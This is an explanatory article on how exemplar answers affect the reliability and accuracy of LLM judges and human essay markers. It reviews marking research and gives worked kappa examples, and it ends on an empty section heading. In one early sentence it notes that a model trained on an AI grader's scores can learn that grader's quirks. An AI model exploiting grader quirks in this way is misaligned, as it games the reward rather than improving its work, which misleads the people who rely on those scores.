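# Exemplar answers in AI grading: reliability and conformity

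## What is an exemplar answer, and how can graders agree and still be wrong?

An AI grader is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to score a response or choose the better of two. Researchers usually call it an "LLM judge". Education researchers try these graders on student work, including national exams. For example, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) concerns essays by Estonian school-leavers. AI developers use them to mark the output of other AI models, sometimes during training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) work with a training method in which an AI grader scores a model's responses against written criteria, and the score becomes the reward the model learns from. The model can therefore learn the grader's consistent quirks.

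An exemplar answer is a sample response that a grader sees as guidance. Many AI graders use one, and human essay markers did so long before language models existed. The argument for exemplars is that a marker who has seen a good answer has a clearer idea of the standard, and two markers who have seen the same one should give more similar marks. But markers may also start to reward answers for resembling the sample. Both effects would make graders agree more often, so agreement is hard to interpret.

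### What an AI grader sees

An AI grader works from its training and its prompt, the text that the user supplies. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, divides the prompt into the item to be graded, the type of evaluation, the criteria and, in some set-ups, reference material.

Evaluation usually takes one of two forms. In single grading, the grader sees a question and one response, and returns a score or a verdict of correct or incorrect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, includes a prompt template in which the grader gives its reasoning and then rates the response from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". In pairwise grading, the grader sees the question and two responses and names the better one. The two formats can give different results. According to the survey, a grader may score one response 5 and another 4, then fail to prefer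 the first when it compares them directly.

An exemplar probably affects single and pairwise grading somewhat differently. In single grading, it may be the only other response the grader sees, and so the only point of comparison. In pairwise grading, the grader can already compare the two candidates, but if both are good, the grader might choose the one more like the exemplar.

### Three kinds of exemplar, and the rubric

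A reference answer is a response that the prompt presents as correct or excellent. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote questions and reference answers. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects the accounts for calendar year 2023. The lease starts on 1 April 2023 and has payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The reference answer adds the payments and halves the total to get an annual expense of $10,500. Nine twelfths of that is $7,875, and subtracting the $3,000 already paid leaves $4,875 to accrue.

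Someone else might spread the $21,000 over 24 months, get $875 a month and multiply by nine to reach the same $7,875. This is a simple example of a divergent answer, meaning a good or correct response that differs from the exemplar in wording, method, content or form.

An anchor paper, also called a benchmark text, is a real student response that examiners have chosen to illustrate one point on a marking scale. It need not be a good response, since an essay that earned 3 out of 5 can be an anchor paper for a 3. MCAS (2018), the Massachusetts state testing programme, has its scorers frequently refer back to a set of anchor papers.

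A scored example is a sample response in an AI grader's prompt together with the mark it earned. *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a prompt containing only the scoring criteria with one that also includes several answers human markers had judged correct and several they had judged incorrect. Some designers attach a reason to each mark. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) proposes explaining why a response earns its score rather than the one just above or below. An anchor paper becomes a scored example when someone copies it into a prompt with its mark, so the categories partly overlap.

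A rubric, unlike an exemplar, is a written list of criteria or descriptions of score levels, and it need not contain a sample response. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) quotes a rubric that defines a score of 3 as "Response includes the required concept and provides two supporting details". *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) treats a rubric as a weighted set of checkable statements, such as "The answer cites the correct theorem".

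An exemplar gives the grader more irrelevant detail than a rubric does. A rubric is meant to name the properties that matter. An exemplar has those properties along with a particular length, order, vocabulary and method, and the grader often can't tell from a single exemplar which of these the mark depends on. Two scored examples that earned the same mark by different methods would at least show that the method can vary.

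Rubrics can have the same problem. If a rubric's author wrote the criterion about the theorem with one proof in mind, a valid proof that uses another theorem fails that criterion.

### Accuracy, reliability, bias and conformity

Accuracy is how often a grader's verdict matches the best available judgement of the response's quality. That judgement is close to a fact for the lease question, but for an essay it is usually the opinion of experienced readers, who also make mistakes and disagree with each other.

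Reliability is how consistently a grader marks the same answers when it sees them again, or how closely different graders' marks agree. Graders can be reliable in both ways and still give the wrong marks.

Bias is error that runs consistently in one direction or follows a feature irrelevant to quality, such as response length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives an example from pairwise grading. A grader that always prefers the first response will repeat its verdicts perfectly but have the largest possible position bias.

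Conformity is a grader's bias toward responses that resemble the exemplar over others of equal quality. Quality has to be held equal because good answers often resemble a good exemplar, so even a fair grader will tend to give higher marks to responses that look more like it.

An answer's resemblance to an exemplar may not reflect its quality. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, note that a student's answer may share words with the reference answer but state a wrong relation, or express the right idea with little overlap in wording.

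Suppose the question is why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one, and the reference answer is "Metal conducts heat away from the hand faster than wood". A student who writes "Wood conducts heat away from the hand faster than metal" is wrong despite using exactly the same words. Another student writes "Your skin loses warmth more quickly when you touch the metal one", which is right but shares few words with the reference. A grader that relies on similar wording will tend to pass the wrong answer (a false positive) and fail the right one (a false negative).

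Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. Raw agreement can look impressive for uninteresting reasons. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random, without reading them, will agree on 82% of them: both pass 81% and both fail 1%. Kappa removes the agreement that one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of answers on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The two random graders above score 0. Kappa is negative when two graders agree less often than they would by chance.

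Kappa has two common uses that are easy to confuse. It measures reliability when calculated between two AI graders, and chance-corrected accuracy when calculated between an AI grader and human experts, whose verdicts serve as the standard. A high kappa therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the AI grader was compared with another AI grader or with experts. Krumdick and colleagues compare AI graders with experts.

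### An invented example with 100 answers

In this invented example, a class hands in 100 answers, 60 correct and 40 incorrect. Of the correct answers, 45 are like the exemplar and 15 are not.

Two AI graders use the same exemplar to grade 100 answers. Both accept the 45 correct answers that resemble it and reject the 40 incorrect answers and the 15 correct answers that look different. Each grader is 85% accurate, and they agree on all 100 answers. Each accepts 45% and rejects 55%, so chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and kappa is (1 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 1.0.

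Another two graders have no exemplar. Each misgrades 15% of answers of every type, so accuracy is again 85%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of answers. Each accepts 85% of the 60 correct answers and 15% of the 40 incorrect ones, 57 in all, so chance agreement is 0.57² + 0.43² ≈ 0.51. Kappa is therefore (0.745 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.48.

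| | Graders who share the exemplar | Graders without it (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each grader | 85% | 85% |
| Correct answers that each grader rejects | 15 | 9 |
| Of these, answers unlike the exemplar | 15 | 2.25 |
| Incorrect answers that each grader accepts | 0 | 6 |
| Answers that both graders get wrong | 15 | 2.25 |
| Agreement | 100% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.0 | about 0.48 |

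Each grader makes as many mistakes as before, although someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the exemplar had greatly improved the marking. The mistakes are now distributed differently. An able student with an unusual approach used to have a 15% risk of rejection and is now certain to be rejected.

The change also makes the mistakes harder to catch. Many exams send an answer to a third reader when two graders disagree. Without the exemplar, the graders disagree on 25.5 answers on average. If a perfect third reader settled those, only the 2.25 shared errors would remain, and accuracy would rise to 97.75%. With the exemplar, the graders never disagree, so nothing goes to the third reader and accuracy stays at 85%. Agreement is also better evidence that a grade is correct when the graders work without the exemplar, because they are then right in 97% of the cases where they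 agree (72.25 out of 74.5), compared with 85% when they use it.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) express this loss as an effective number of graders, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Independent errors have a correlation of 0, so the two graders without the exemplar count as two. The two who share it make identical errors, with a correlation of 1, so they count as one because the second adds no information about correctness. The formula summarises lost evidence but does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

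Kappa would still have been 1.0 if the graders who share the exemplar had been more or less than 85% accurate. They would have been 95% accurate if only 5 of the 60 correct answers had been unlike the exemplar, and 75% accurate if 25 had been. A rise in agreement therefore cannot by itself show a rise in accuracy. The Center for Assessment similarly says of human markers that agreement statistics do not establish how much inaccuracy is present or of what type. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that errors which cluster together can even raise a reliability coefficient.

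The example exaggerates both cases. A real grader with an exemplar will accept some answers that differ from it, and real graders without one make correlated errors, especially if they are copies of the same model or learned from similar data. Some of their agreement is therefore probably shared error even without an exemplar. The research question is how much shared error an exemplar adds.

### Two explanations for higher agreement

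Suppose AI graders agree more often after receiving an exemplar. One hypothesis is that the exemplar has clarified what the question asks for and how complete an answer has to be, so the graders make fewer errors and agree because they are right. On this hypothesis, correct answers that differ from the exemplar should fare at least as well as before. A grader that understands the lease question better should have less trouble grading a monthly calculation, even though the exemplar used an annual one.

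The rival hypothesis is that the graders now agree because they all compare each response with the same exemplar. This predicts more false negatives among correct answers that differ from the exemplar, and more false positives among incorrect answers that resemble it, like the one about the wooden spoon.

Both hypotheses predict a higher kappa between graders, so measuring kappa cannot show which is right. Overall accuracy is a better guide but can still mislead when divergent answers are rare. In a variation on the invented example, suppose an exemplar cuts a grader's errors to 4 among the 85 answers that are incorrect or like the exemplar, but raises them to 9 among the 15 divergent ones. Total errors fall from 15 to 13, so accuracy rises to 87%, but the grader now rejects 60% of divergent answers instead of 15%. Both hypotheses would then be partly true of the same grader. Detecting this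 requires counting errors on divergent answers separately, with and without the exemplar.

It also requires a standard that does not depend on the exemplar. If the experts in the invented example had based their "true" verdicts on the same sample answer and rejected the same 15 responses, the two graders who share it would have matched the experts on all 100 answers, for a measured accuracy of 100%.

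## What have anchor papers done for human essay markers?

Without guidance, readers disagree widely about the quality of essays. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 people grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they worked without common criteria. Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received seven or more.

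With that many readers, a few eccentric ones can spread a paper's grades across most of the scale, so the correlations between readers are more informative. A correlation of 1 means two readers' grades rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was .31. Averages by profession ranged from .22 for business executives to .41 for English teachers (Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh, 2023, *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*).

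Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variability in grades to chance or to individual readers' preferences. They also found some agreement about merit, and five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences. The schools differed in whether they gave most weight to ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording.

The study was meant to show how people grade when nobody controls the grading, and its mix of professions probably produced more disagreement than an exam board would see. By contrast, Meadows and Billington, in their 2005 review of research on marking reliability, describe a 1967 experiment by Follman and Anderson in which five examiners, each using whatever criteria they liked, reached a consistency of .95. Almost everyone in that experiment had studied English in a school of education, and Follman and Anderson suspected that this shared background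 explained the agreement. Markers can agree closely without an exemplar, so a fair test of anchor papers needs a comparison group that marks without them.

### How the US national assessment trains its scorers

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American school students in reading, mathematics, writing and other subjects. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the government agency that runs it, has published unusually detailed accounts of the scoring. According to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* (2005), the people who write a question also draft its scoring guide, NAEP's term for a rubric. The guide defines two to five score levels, or up to six for writing.

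NAEP then tries the question on a national sample and collects about 500 responses. A committee of educators, subject specialists and curriculum experts compares the draft guide with real responses to check that it separates the levels properly. The committee also oversees the choice of anchor papers and practice papers. In a later description, NCES says these papers are chosen from 200 sample responses per question.

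NAEP rarely changes a question's scoring guide after using the question in a full assessment, because it needs to compare results from different years. If a new type of response turns up later, staff add notes on how to score it. A committee's choice based on a few hundred early responses can therefore affect the marking for as long as the question is in use.

NCES's *Training for Scoring of NAEP Items* (2022) explains that trainers study the materials before they prepare their sessions. Scorers join later, in teams that NCES says have a trainer, a supervisor and 10 to 12 scorers. Each team learns one question and scores every response to it before moving to the next.

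Each scorer gets a packet with the question, the scoring guide, the anchor papers, and sets of practice and qualifying papers. According to NCES's *Training Packets* (2008), the trainer reads aloud the question and then the description of each score level, before taking the team through the anchor papers, which come with notes explaining their scores. The scorers then mark practice papers themselves and discuss the results.

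For long questions and some of the harder short ones, scorers also have to pass a test. Staff prepare two sets of 10 to 12 papers that experts have already scored. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008) requires a scorer to match the experts' scores exactly on 90% of papers for a question with two score levels, 80% for three levels and 70% for four to six. If a scorer fails, a trainer can put them on probation, give them more training or ask for their removal. The sets cover the range of scores and include "examples of common student responses", so the test is a weaker measure of how a scorer would handle an uncommon one.

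Checks continue after that. In the 2005 account, a second scorer marked at least 25% of responses in the national samples and 5% in the much larger state samples. Specialists also reread a random selection of scored papers, and scorers periodically marked calibration papers to show that their standard had not drifted.

Even with all this, agreement on essays was moderate. NCES reports that in the 2007 writing assessment, which used a six-point scale, the first and second scores matched exactly 51% to 75% of the time, depending on the question, with a median of 61%.

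Comparing these figures with the 1961 ones doesn't isolate the effect of anchor papers. The essays, readers, scales and statistics were all different, and NAEP scorers had a guide, discussions and supervision as well as anchors. NAEP also removes scorers who fail to match the experts, which would raise agreement even if the training taught scorers nothing.

Research on whole training programmes is mixed. Meadows and Billington describe a 1962 study by Black in which 19 examiners marked the same English script ten days after a briefing and gave it marks ranging from 24% to 54%. In a 1988 study by Breland and Jones, markers who trained and worked together reached a reliability of .75, compared with an average of .62 for markers who worked at home from written instructions. Neither study isolated the effect of the sample papers.

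### Severity and rank order

Bouwer and colleagues came closer to isolating it. In their first study, 36 undergraduates in language and communication marked letters by upper-primary pupils in the Netherlands. Each of 34 pupils contributed two letters complaining to a fictional company about a promotion, one involving Yummy Yummy candy bars and the other Smurfs. Each rater saw only one of the two sets and had no training.

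Each rater was randomly assigned one of three methods. Eleven marked holistically, scoring their general impression of each letter from 1 to 10 with five criteria in mind: content, structure, style, genre conventions and mechanics. Thirteen used a checklist of 15 features, such as a formal salutation, and gave a point for each one present. The other twelve compared each letter with five benchmark texts, placed at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 on an open-ended scale. A note beside each benchmark explained its position using the same five criteria.

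The benchmarks were real pupils' letters that a jury of three had already scored. The researchers chose letters whose scores fell at the right points in the distribution and on which the jurors had agreed closely. The scale therefore left out letters that had divided the jury.

The first result showed no statistically significant differences in single-rater reliability between benchmarks, the checklist and holistic marking. Single-rater reliability estimates how closely one rater's marks would match another's in the order and spacing of the texts. For the candy letters, it was .64 with benchmarks, .64 with the checklist and .48 with holistic marking. For the Smurf letters, holistic marking had the highest reliability at .60, followed by the checklist at .54 and benchmarks at .48.

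Adding raters did more. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of k raters from the reliability ρ of one:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A single-rater reliability of .48 rises to .65 with two raters. All three methods needed at least two raters to reach .70, the level the researchers considered acceptable.

The second result looks much better for benchmarks. Variance measures how spread out a set of marks is, and researchers can divide it into components by source. Some comes from differences in pupils' ability, some from one task getting lower marks than the other, and some from individual pupils doing better on one task than on the other. The rater component reflects severity, meaning that some raters consistently give lower marks than others. The remainder includes disagreements about particular letters and random error.

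| Source of the spread in marks | Holistic | Benchmarks | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between pupils | 23% | 33% | 28% |
| Differences between tasks | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Pupils doing better on one task than the other | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| Differences in rater severity | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| Disagreements about particular letters, and error | 26% | 35% | 37% |

Rater severity accounted for 35% of the variance with holistic marking but only 8% with benchmarks. This is compatible with the null result because differences in severity don't affect the reliability coefficient. If one rater gives three letters marks of 4, 5 and 6 and another gives them 6, 7 and 8, their marks correlate perfectly even though the second rater is always two marks more generous.

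The components in the table show the same thing. For a single task, the real differences between letters are the sum of the first and third rows. With benchmarks this sum is 51, against 35 for particular disagreements and error, so consistency is 51 / (51 + 35) = .59. The same calculation gives .56 for holistic marking and .60 for the checklist, so the three methods hardly differ. If severity also counts as error, the figures are .54 for benchmarks, .55 for the checklist and only .35 for holistic marking.

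So the benchmarks seem to have given raters a common idea of what a particular mark meant, without helping them much to agree on which letters were better. A shared standard is still useful when different markers mark different students, because a student's mark then depends less on how harsh the marker is. It matters less when one teacher marks a whole class, or when an exam board can correct for a consistently harsh marker by adding marks afterwards.

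The checklist reduced the severity component just as far without any sample texts, so raters did not need exemplars to achieve that reduction. The holistic figure is also fairly uncertain. Only four raters marked the candy letters holistically and seven marked the Smurf letters that way, so one or two unusually harsh raters could have raised the 35% considerably.

Benchmarks had a clearer advantage over the checklist for judging a pupil's general writing ability. Checklist marks depended more on the task. Bouwer and colleagues estimated that four tasks and two raters would give a sufficiently general measure with benchmarks, while the other methods would need at least three raters.

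The study had no independent measure of each letter's true quality, so it could not test accuracy directly. But after a correction for unreliability, benchmark marks correlated with holistic marks at 1.00 for the candy letters and .96 for the Smurf letters. This is some evidence against conformity, because if raters had rewarded resemblance to the benchmarks, their marks should have differed more from those of raters who never saw them. A correlation across 34 letters could still be this high if one or two good letters were marked down for being different.

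### Using benchmarks from another task

The second study tested how similar the benchmarks must be to the texts being marked. Ten new undergraduates had 15 minutes of training and then marked 120 letters each. Five used the candy benchmarks and five used the Smurf benchmarks. They first marked 40 letters from the same task as their benchmarks, then 40 from the other promotion, and finally 40 of a different genre, in which pupils advised another child on how to get good grades for writing.

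Changing the topic made no significant difference. With the candy benchmarks, the five raters' combined reliability was .92 for candy letters and .90 for Smurf letters. With the Smurf benchmarks, it was .92 for candy letters and .91 for Smurf letters. Raters who were matching specific content would presumably have had more trouble when the letters and benchmarks were on different topics.

Changing the genre may have reduced reliability. With the Smurf benchmarks, reliability fell from .92 for the two sets of promotion letters to .84 for the advice letters, a statistically significant drop. With the candy benchmarks, it fell from .91 to .87, which was not significant. These figures are for five raters together, which makes the change look small. For a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a fall from about .70 to .51 with the Smurf benchmarks.

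The raters also found the advice letters much harder to mark. They rated them 1.30 on a five-point scale where lower numbers meant more difficulty, compared with 3.90 for letters that matched their benchmarks in topic and genre. But they always marked the advice letters last, after 80 others, and may have been tired. No group marked the advice letters without benchmarks, so it is possible that such letters are harder to mark consistently whatever the method.

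### When model essays do not steady the marking

A model essay gives markers a fixed point of comparison, which should in principle make their marks depend less on whichever essay they read before. Hughes and Keeling tested this in 1984. According to a bibliography's summary of the experiment, quoted in *Research* (RayS, 2011), a blog post on essay scoring, essays got higher marks after poor scripts than after good ones, and the effect "persisted despite the use of model essays during scoring".

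Reading order is another source of shared error. If two markers read the essays in the same order, a weak essay will tend to make both of them too generous to the next one. Bouwer and colleagues kept the order of letters the same for all raters in their second study, so part of the high reliability in that study could have come from this effect.

American researchers had earlier developed "Quality Rating Scales", which illustrated different levels of writing with examples. Examiners decided their marks by comparing scripts with these examples. Meadows and Billington report that these scales also did not increase agreement between markers as hoped.

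*What makes marking reliable?* (Baird, Greatorex and Bell, 2004) reports the most direct test of exemplars with professional examiners. The examiners marked for the GCSE, the exam that most pupils in England take at 16. The GCSE English mark scheme divided the marks into bands, each with a written description. Examiners chose the band that fitted best and then picked a mark within it.

One group of English examiners received no exemplar scripts, a second received scripts from the middle of each band, and a third received scripts that had only just reached the band. The exemplars came with marks from the principal examiner, who sets the standard for the whole exam, and explanations of those marks. The researchers then measured how far each examiner's marks were from the principal examiner's.

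Greatorex, Baird and Bell (2002), in *'Tools for the trade'*, report no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. This is striking because accuracy was measured against the principal examiner's marks, so seeing how the principal examiner marked the exemplars should have given examiners an advantage. Meadows and Billington say that the group without exemplars marked most accurately, but since the difference was not significant, this is weak evidence that exemplars did harm.

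The exemplars did affect severity. Examiners who had seen scripts from the middle of each band marked more strictly than either of the other groups. Baird and colleagues suggest that examiners were used to thinking about the minimum for a band, and mistook the mid-band scripts for borderline ones. For example, if a band runs from 11 to 15 marks, an examiner who takes a 13-mark exemplar as the minimum will put work worth 11 or 12 in the band below.

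A group of examiners can become stricter without becoming less accurate on average. An examiner who marks one script two marks too high and the next two too low is as far from the right marks as one who marks both two too low, but only the second examiner is severe.

In a second experiment, all the history examiners had exemplar scripts. Some attended a meeting where the principal examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme, some reached decisions together, and some had no meeting. Agreement between examiners did not differ significantly across the groups. Because every group had the scripts, this is evidence about meetings more than about exemplars.

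These examiners were already experienced. The history examiners had marked another paper in the same qualification, and Greatorex and colleagues think this experience and a strong mark scheme may have been enough for consistent marking. Exemplars might help beginners more. The trials also did not include the monitoring and mark adjustments used in a live exam.

The examiners still valued exemplars. Thirty-five of the 45 history examiners answered a questionnaire, and they rated the usefulness of exemplar scripts at 5.40 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the mark scheme and the meeting at 6.25 each. An examiner's confidence in exemplars is therefore poor evidence that they improve the marks.

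### Different anchors, different marks

If exemplars can change how strictly people mark, the choice of exemplar matters. *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) tested this by having separate groups of raters mark the same essays with the same rubric but one of two sets of anchor papers. One set came from the same school grade as the essays, and the other came from across three grades.

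The marks differed in level, as one might expect, since an essay that looks strong beside the work of classmates can look ordinary beside that of older pupils. But the rank order of the essays also changed. An exam board could correct a difference in level by adjusting every mark by the same amount, but this wouldn't correct a change in rank order, which means that the two sets of anchors favoured different students.

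The researchers analysed the marks with Rasch models, which estimate each essay's quality and each rater's severity on a common scale. They assumed that the anchors had caused the differences, rather than one group being harsher overall. That is plausible, especially for the rank order, which a uniformly harsher group would not change. But the two groups were different people, who might have valued different things in an essay whichever anchors they used.

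If the anchors were responsible, markers within each of two teams could agree well with each other while the teams ranked the same students differently. The rubric would not reveal the problem, because both teams used the same one. Sadler, whom Meadows and Billington cite, argued in 1987 that a few exemplars cannot define a standard when several criteria count, because work at the same standard can differ in many ways. For example, an anchor for a middling score might have lively ideas and poor spelling, or dull ideas and good spelling.

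## Do human markers mark down good answers that differ from the exemplars?

Critics of standardised marking argue that it penalises good but unexpected answers. They say a rubric and a few sample answers give markers a fixed idea of good work, so markers look for that and overlook other merits. Mabry, who wrote the 1999 article "Writing to the Rubric", is one of these critics. In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) list Mabry among several critics who call rubrics reductive, because an essay can do well on each separate feature without being good writing.

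Stephen Wiseman, chief examiner for a school-entrance exam in Devon, made this complaint in 1949, writing that when he marked essays feature by feature, he frequently found that the obvious best essay had not come top. Haswell and Elliot (2019) quote the passage in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*. In it, Wiseman also calls himself a confirmed believer in the rival method, marking by general impression. He was relying on his own view of which essay was best.

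Reports like Wiseman's can show that an experienced reader found something wrong with a set of marks, but not how often this happens or whether other readers would agree. An analysis of rubrics can show what they leave out, and interviews and discussions with markers can show how an unusual answer might lose marks. To establish that such answers do lose marks, researchers need an experiment that changes the response while keeping its quality the same.

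### Good answers that the mark scheme leaves out

For *What Scoring Rubrics Teach Students (and Teachers) about Style*, Vanguri collected 120 rubrics from American writing teachers and found the word "style" in only 23. Vanguri notes that the other rubrics may cover style under different names. Markers can also reward a quality that their rubric doesn't mention.

Pollitt, Ahmed and colleagues (2008), in *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment*, looked more closely at how a mark scheme can fail by analysing 1,913 questions and their mark schemes from exams in geography, business studies, and design and technology. They define a question's "outcome space" as all the answers that students give or could give. They want as little of this space as possible to consist of good answers that students actually write but examiners did not expect.

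One question asks for a hardwood commonly used in children's toys, and the mark scheme lists only beech. Pollitt and colleagues point out that the British Toy and Hobby Association, in its advice to GCSE students, also recommends elm and cherry. A marker who followed the scheme literally would reject both.

Another question asks for the weekly wage bill for eight mechanics who each work 40 hours at £11 an hour. The scheme gives one mark for 440 × 8 and one for the answer, £3,520. A student could equally well find the total hours first and write 320 × 11. The choice of method hardly matters if the answer is right, but it can matter if the student makes a slip in the final multiplication. A student who wrote 440 × 8 still gets a mark for that line, but the scheme doesn't mention 320 × 11, so the marker has to decide whether to give a mark for it. A valid but unexpected method is therefore riskier,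 because only the expected one clearly earns partial credit.

A mark scheme that lists the points that earn marks can also undervalue a better answer. One question asks for two advantages of a carbon-fibre bicycle frame and gives up to two marks for each. A student who explains that the frame is light and that it is strong can earn all four marks. A student who explains that it has a good strength-to-weight ratio can earn only two, although Pollitt and colleagues consider this a more sophisticated way to make both points.

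Points schemes can be too generous as well. The scheme for a four-mark question on how glaciers wear away the land lists nine points. Pollitt and colleagues construct an answer that would earn full marks without mentioning the basic process, in which the ice drags rocks across the ground. They think examiners like points schemes because such schemes make marks more consistent. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, a study of British exams from 2006, cites earlier research that also found higher agreement on objective questions than on questions marked by points or levels.

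Pollitt and colleagues also criticise model answers, but on the grounds that most are so much better than real students' work that they don't help a marker decide where the boundary between two marks lies. As a result, markers may rarely give the top marks. That would make marking stricter for everyone, not just for students whose answers differ from the model.

Their preferred remedy is a rule that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. For example, one scheme for a question about the meaning of "renewable" energy accepts any simple statement that the source doesn't run out, including wordings nobody predicted.

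Pollitt and colleagues studied mark schemes rather than the marks examiners awarded, and a sensible examiner would probably accept "cherry" anyway. The wage question also does not show how teachers treat unconventional solutions in mathematics. A scheme may omit a valid method, but only a study of marked work can show how often teachers refuse credit for it.

### How examiners reason about unusual answers

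In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues came closer to real marking. Working for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, they had seven groups of experienced examiners mark and review scripts from the 2016 biology and English language exams. The examiners then met to discuss 120 responses, which the researchers had chosen mainly because the marks differed.

One biology student wrote "mindset" where the mark scheme had "psychological effects". Some examiners accepted this and others didn't, and one thought the response could have got 2 or 4 marks depending on that decision. Another student wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", or narrows, when in fact the blood vessels do. Scanning for the keyword led to a mark that the answer didn't deserve.

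In English, some responses combined qualities in ways the mark scheme did not cover, such as spelling difficult words correctly but misspelling easy ones. Others contained odd claims. One student, planning a school event, wrote that £500 would provide a small city with clean water, and the examiners were unsure whether this should affect a mark for writing. They also thought some responses had subtle strengths that a marker could miss on a first reading.

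This is evidence that unusual answers get inconsistent marks, which is not quite what the critics claim. But inconsistency can lower the average mark for such answers. If every examiner accepts "psychological effects" and only half accept "mindset", a student who writes "mindset" loses half the marks at stake on average, even if the two answers are equally good.

Much of the disagreement had other causes. In 51 of the 64 biology responses, examiners had trouble working out what the student meant, sometimes because of handwriting or missing punctuation. Some of the examiners' explanations may have been guesses, since they didn't always remember what marks they had given.

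Morin and colleagues looked for responses on which examiners differed, so their study would also have missed some of the cases the critics complain about, those in which every examiner undervalued a good answer by the same amount.

Elliott's *What does a good one look like?* analysed two training days for examiners of A-level English, an exam usually taken at 18. The examiners judged scripts partly by how typical they looked of a particular standard, and used signs such as length and "adult" writing. An English examiner in the Ofqual study similarly said, "I see football, I see band 4, straightaway." Examiners who judge this way could mark down a short, plain answer even if it is good.

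Examiners can form an idea of a typical good script from experience as well as from anchor papers. Removing the anchor papers would therefore not stop them from judging scripts by their resemblance to that idea, and a well-chosen set might even correct a misleading stereotype.

### An experiment with two essays on globalisation

Rezaei and Lovorn did vary the response, writing two answers to a question about the history of economic globalisation, its effects, and the role of information technology in it. One answer was polished but described globalisation only in broad terms and did not fully address any part of the question. The other covered every part but contained 20 deliberate errors of spelling, grammar and structure.

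About 330 university students each marked one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. Most of the education students were fairly new teachers, and the other students were mainly studying business or marketing. The rubric gave 25 points each for organisation, synthesis of the argument and understanding of globalisation, 15 for sources and only 10 for mechanics. If the rubric worked as intended, it should have led to higher marks for the complete answer.

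| Markers | Essay | Mean mark without rubric | Mean mark with rubric | Standard deviation without rubric | Standard deviation with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Polished but incomplete | 79.6 | 68.0 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Education | Complete but with errors | 72.8 | 58.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Business | Polished but incomplete | 67.8 | 58.4 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Business | Complete but with errors | 73.1 | 59.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 |

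Without the rubric, education students gave the polished essay about 7 more points than the complete one. With the rubric, the gap grew to 9.5. Business students gave the complete essay about 5 more points without the rubric, but less than 1 more with it. In both subjects, the average marks shifted in favour of the polished essay, which was the worse answer. The marks also became more spread out, so the rubric did not increase agreement.

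Markers gave the polished essay an average of 8.7 out of 15 for its sources, although it cited none. Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that its style impressed markers so much that they overlooked the omission. The 8.7 average is less reliable than the other figures because it comes from 287 markings, even though the two groups that marked the polished essay had only 156 members.

Another weakness of the experiment is that everyone used the rubric second, so some of the change could have come from rereading the essay. The markers also had no training with the rubric, and two essays are a small sample. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a written standard doesn't stop untrained markers from being swayed by mechanics. Nobody in the experiment had an exemplar, so the results aren't evidence against exemplars, which Rezaei and Lovorn recommend using alongside rubrics.

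A rubric can also help an essay with an unconventional form. In *Rubrics in the classroom*, Jeong (2015) asked five experienced teachers at a Korean university to grade 20 short essays by learners of English. Each teacher then regraded five of the essays with a rubric that emphasised ideas and the "author's voice" over grammar. Eighteen of the 25 grades changed. Each teacher's average grade rose, but no single teacher's increase was statistically significant.

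One teacher, whom Jeong calls Ben, had given an essay a C+ partly because it wasn't a proper paragraph. With the rubric he raised it to a B+, because he now noticed its personal voice. The teachers regraded while Jeong was interviewing them about their grades, which may have encouraged them to follow the rubric. But Ben's account shows how a written standard can draw a marker's attention to a merit they would otherwise have missed.

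Neither study tested anchor papers. A direct test would compare the scores that markers with and without anchors give to equally good answers, some similar to the anchors and some different.

No experiment appears to have tested whether human markers mark down good answers that differ from the exemplars. Bouwer and colleagues came closest when they had raters use benchmarks from another genre, but they measured how consistent the marks were, not whether good texts unlike the benchmarks got lower marks.

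### Training can change habits without improving accuracy

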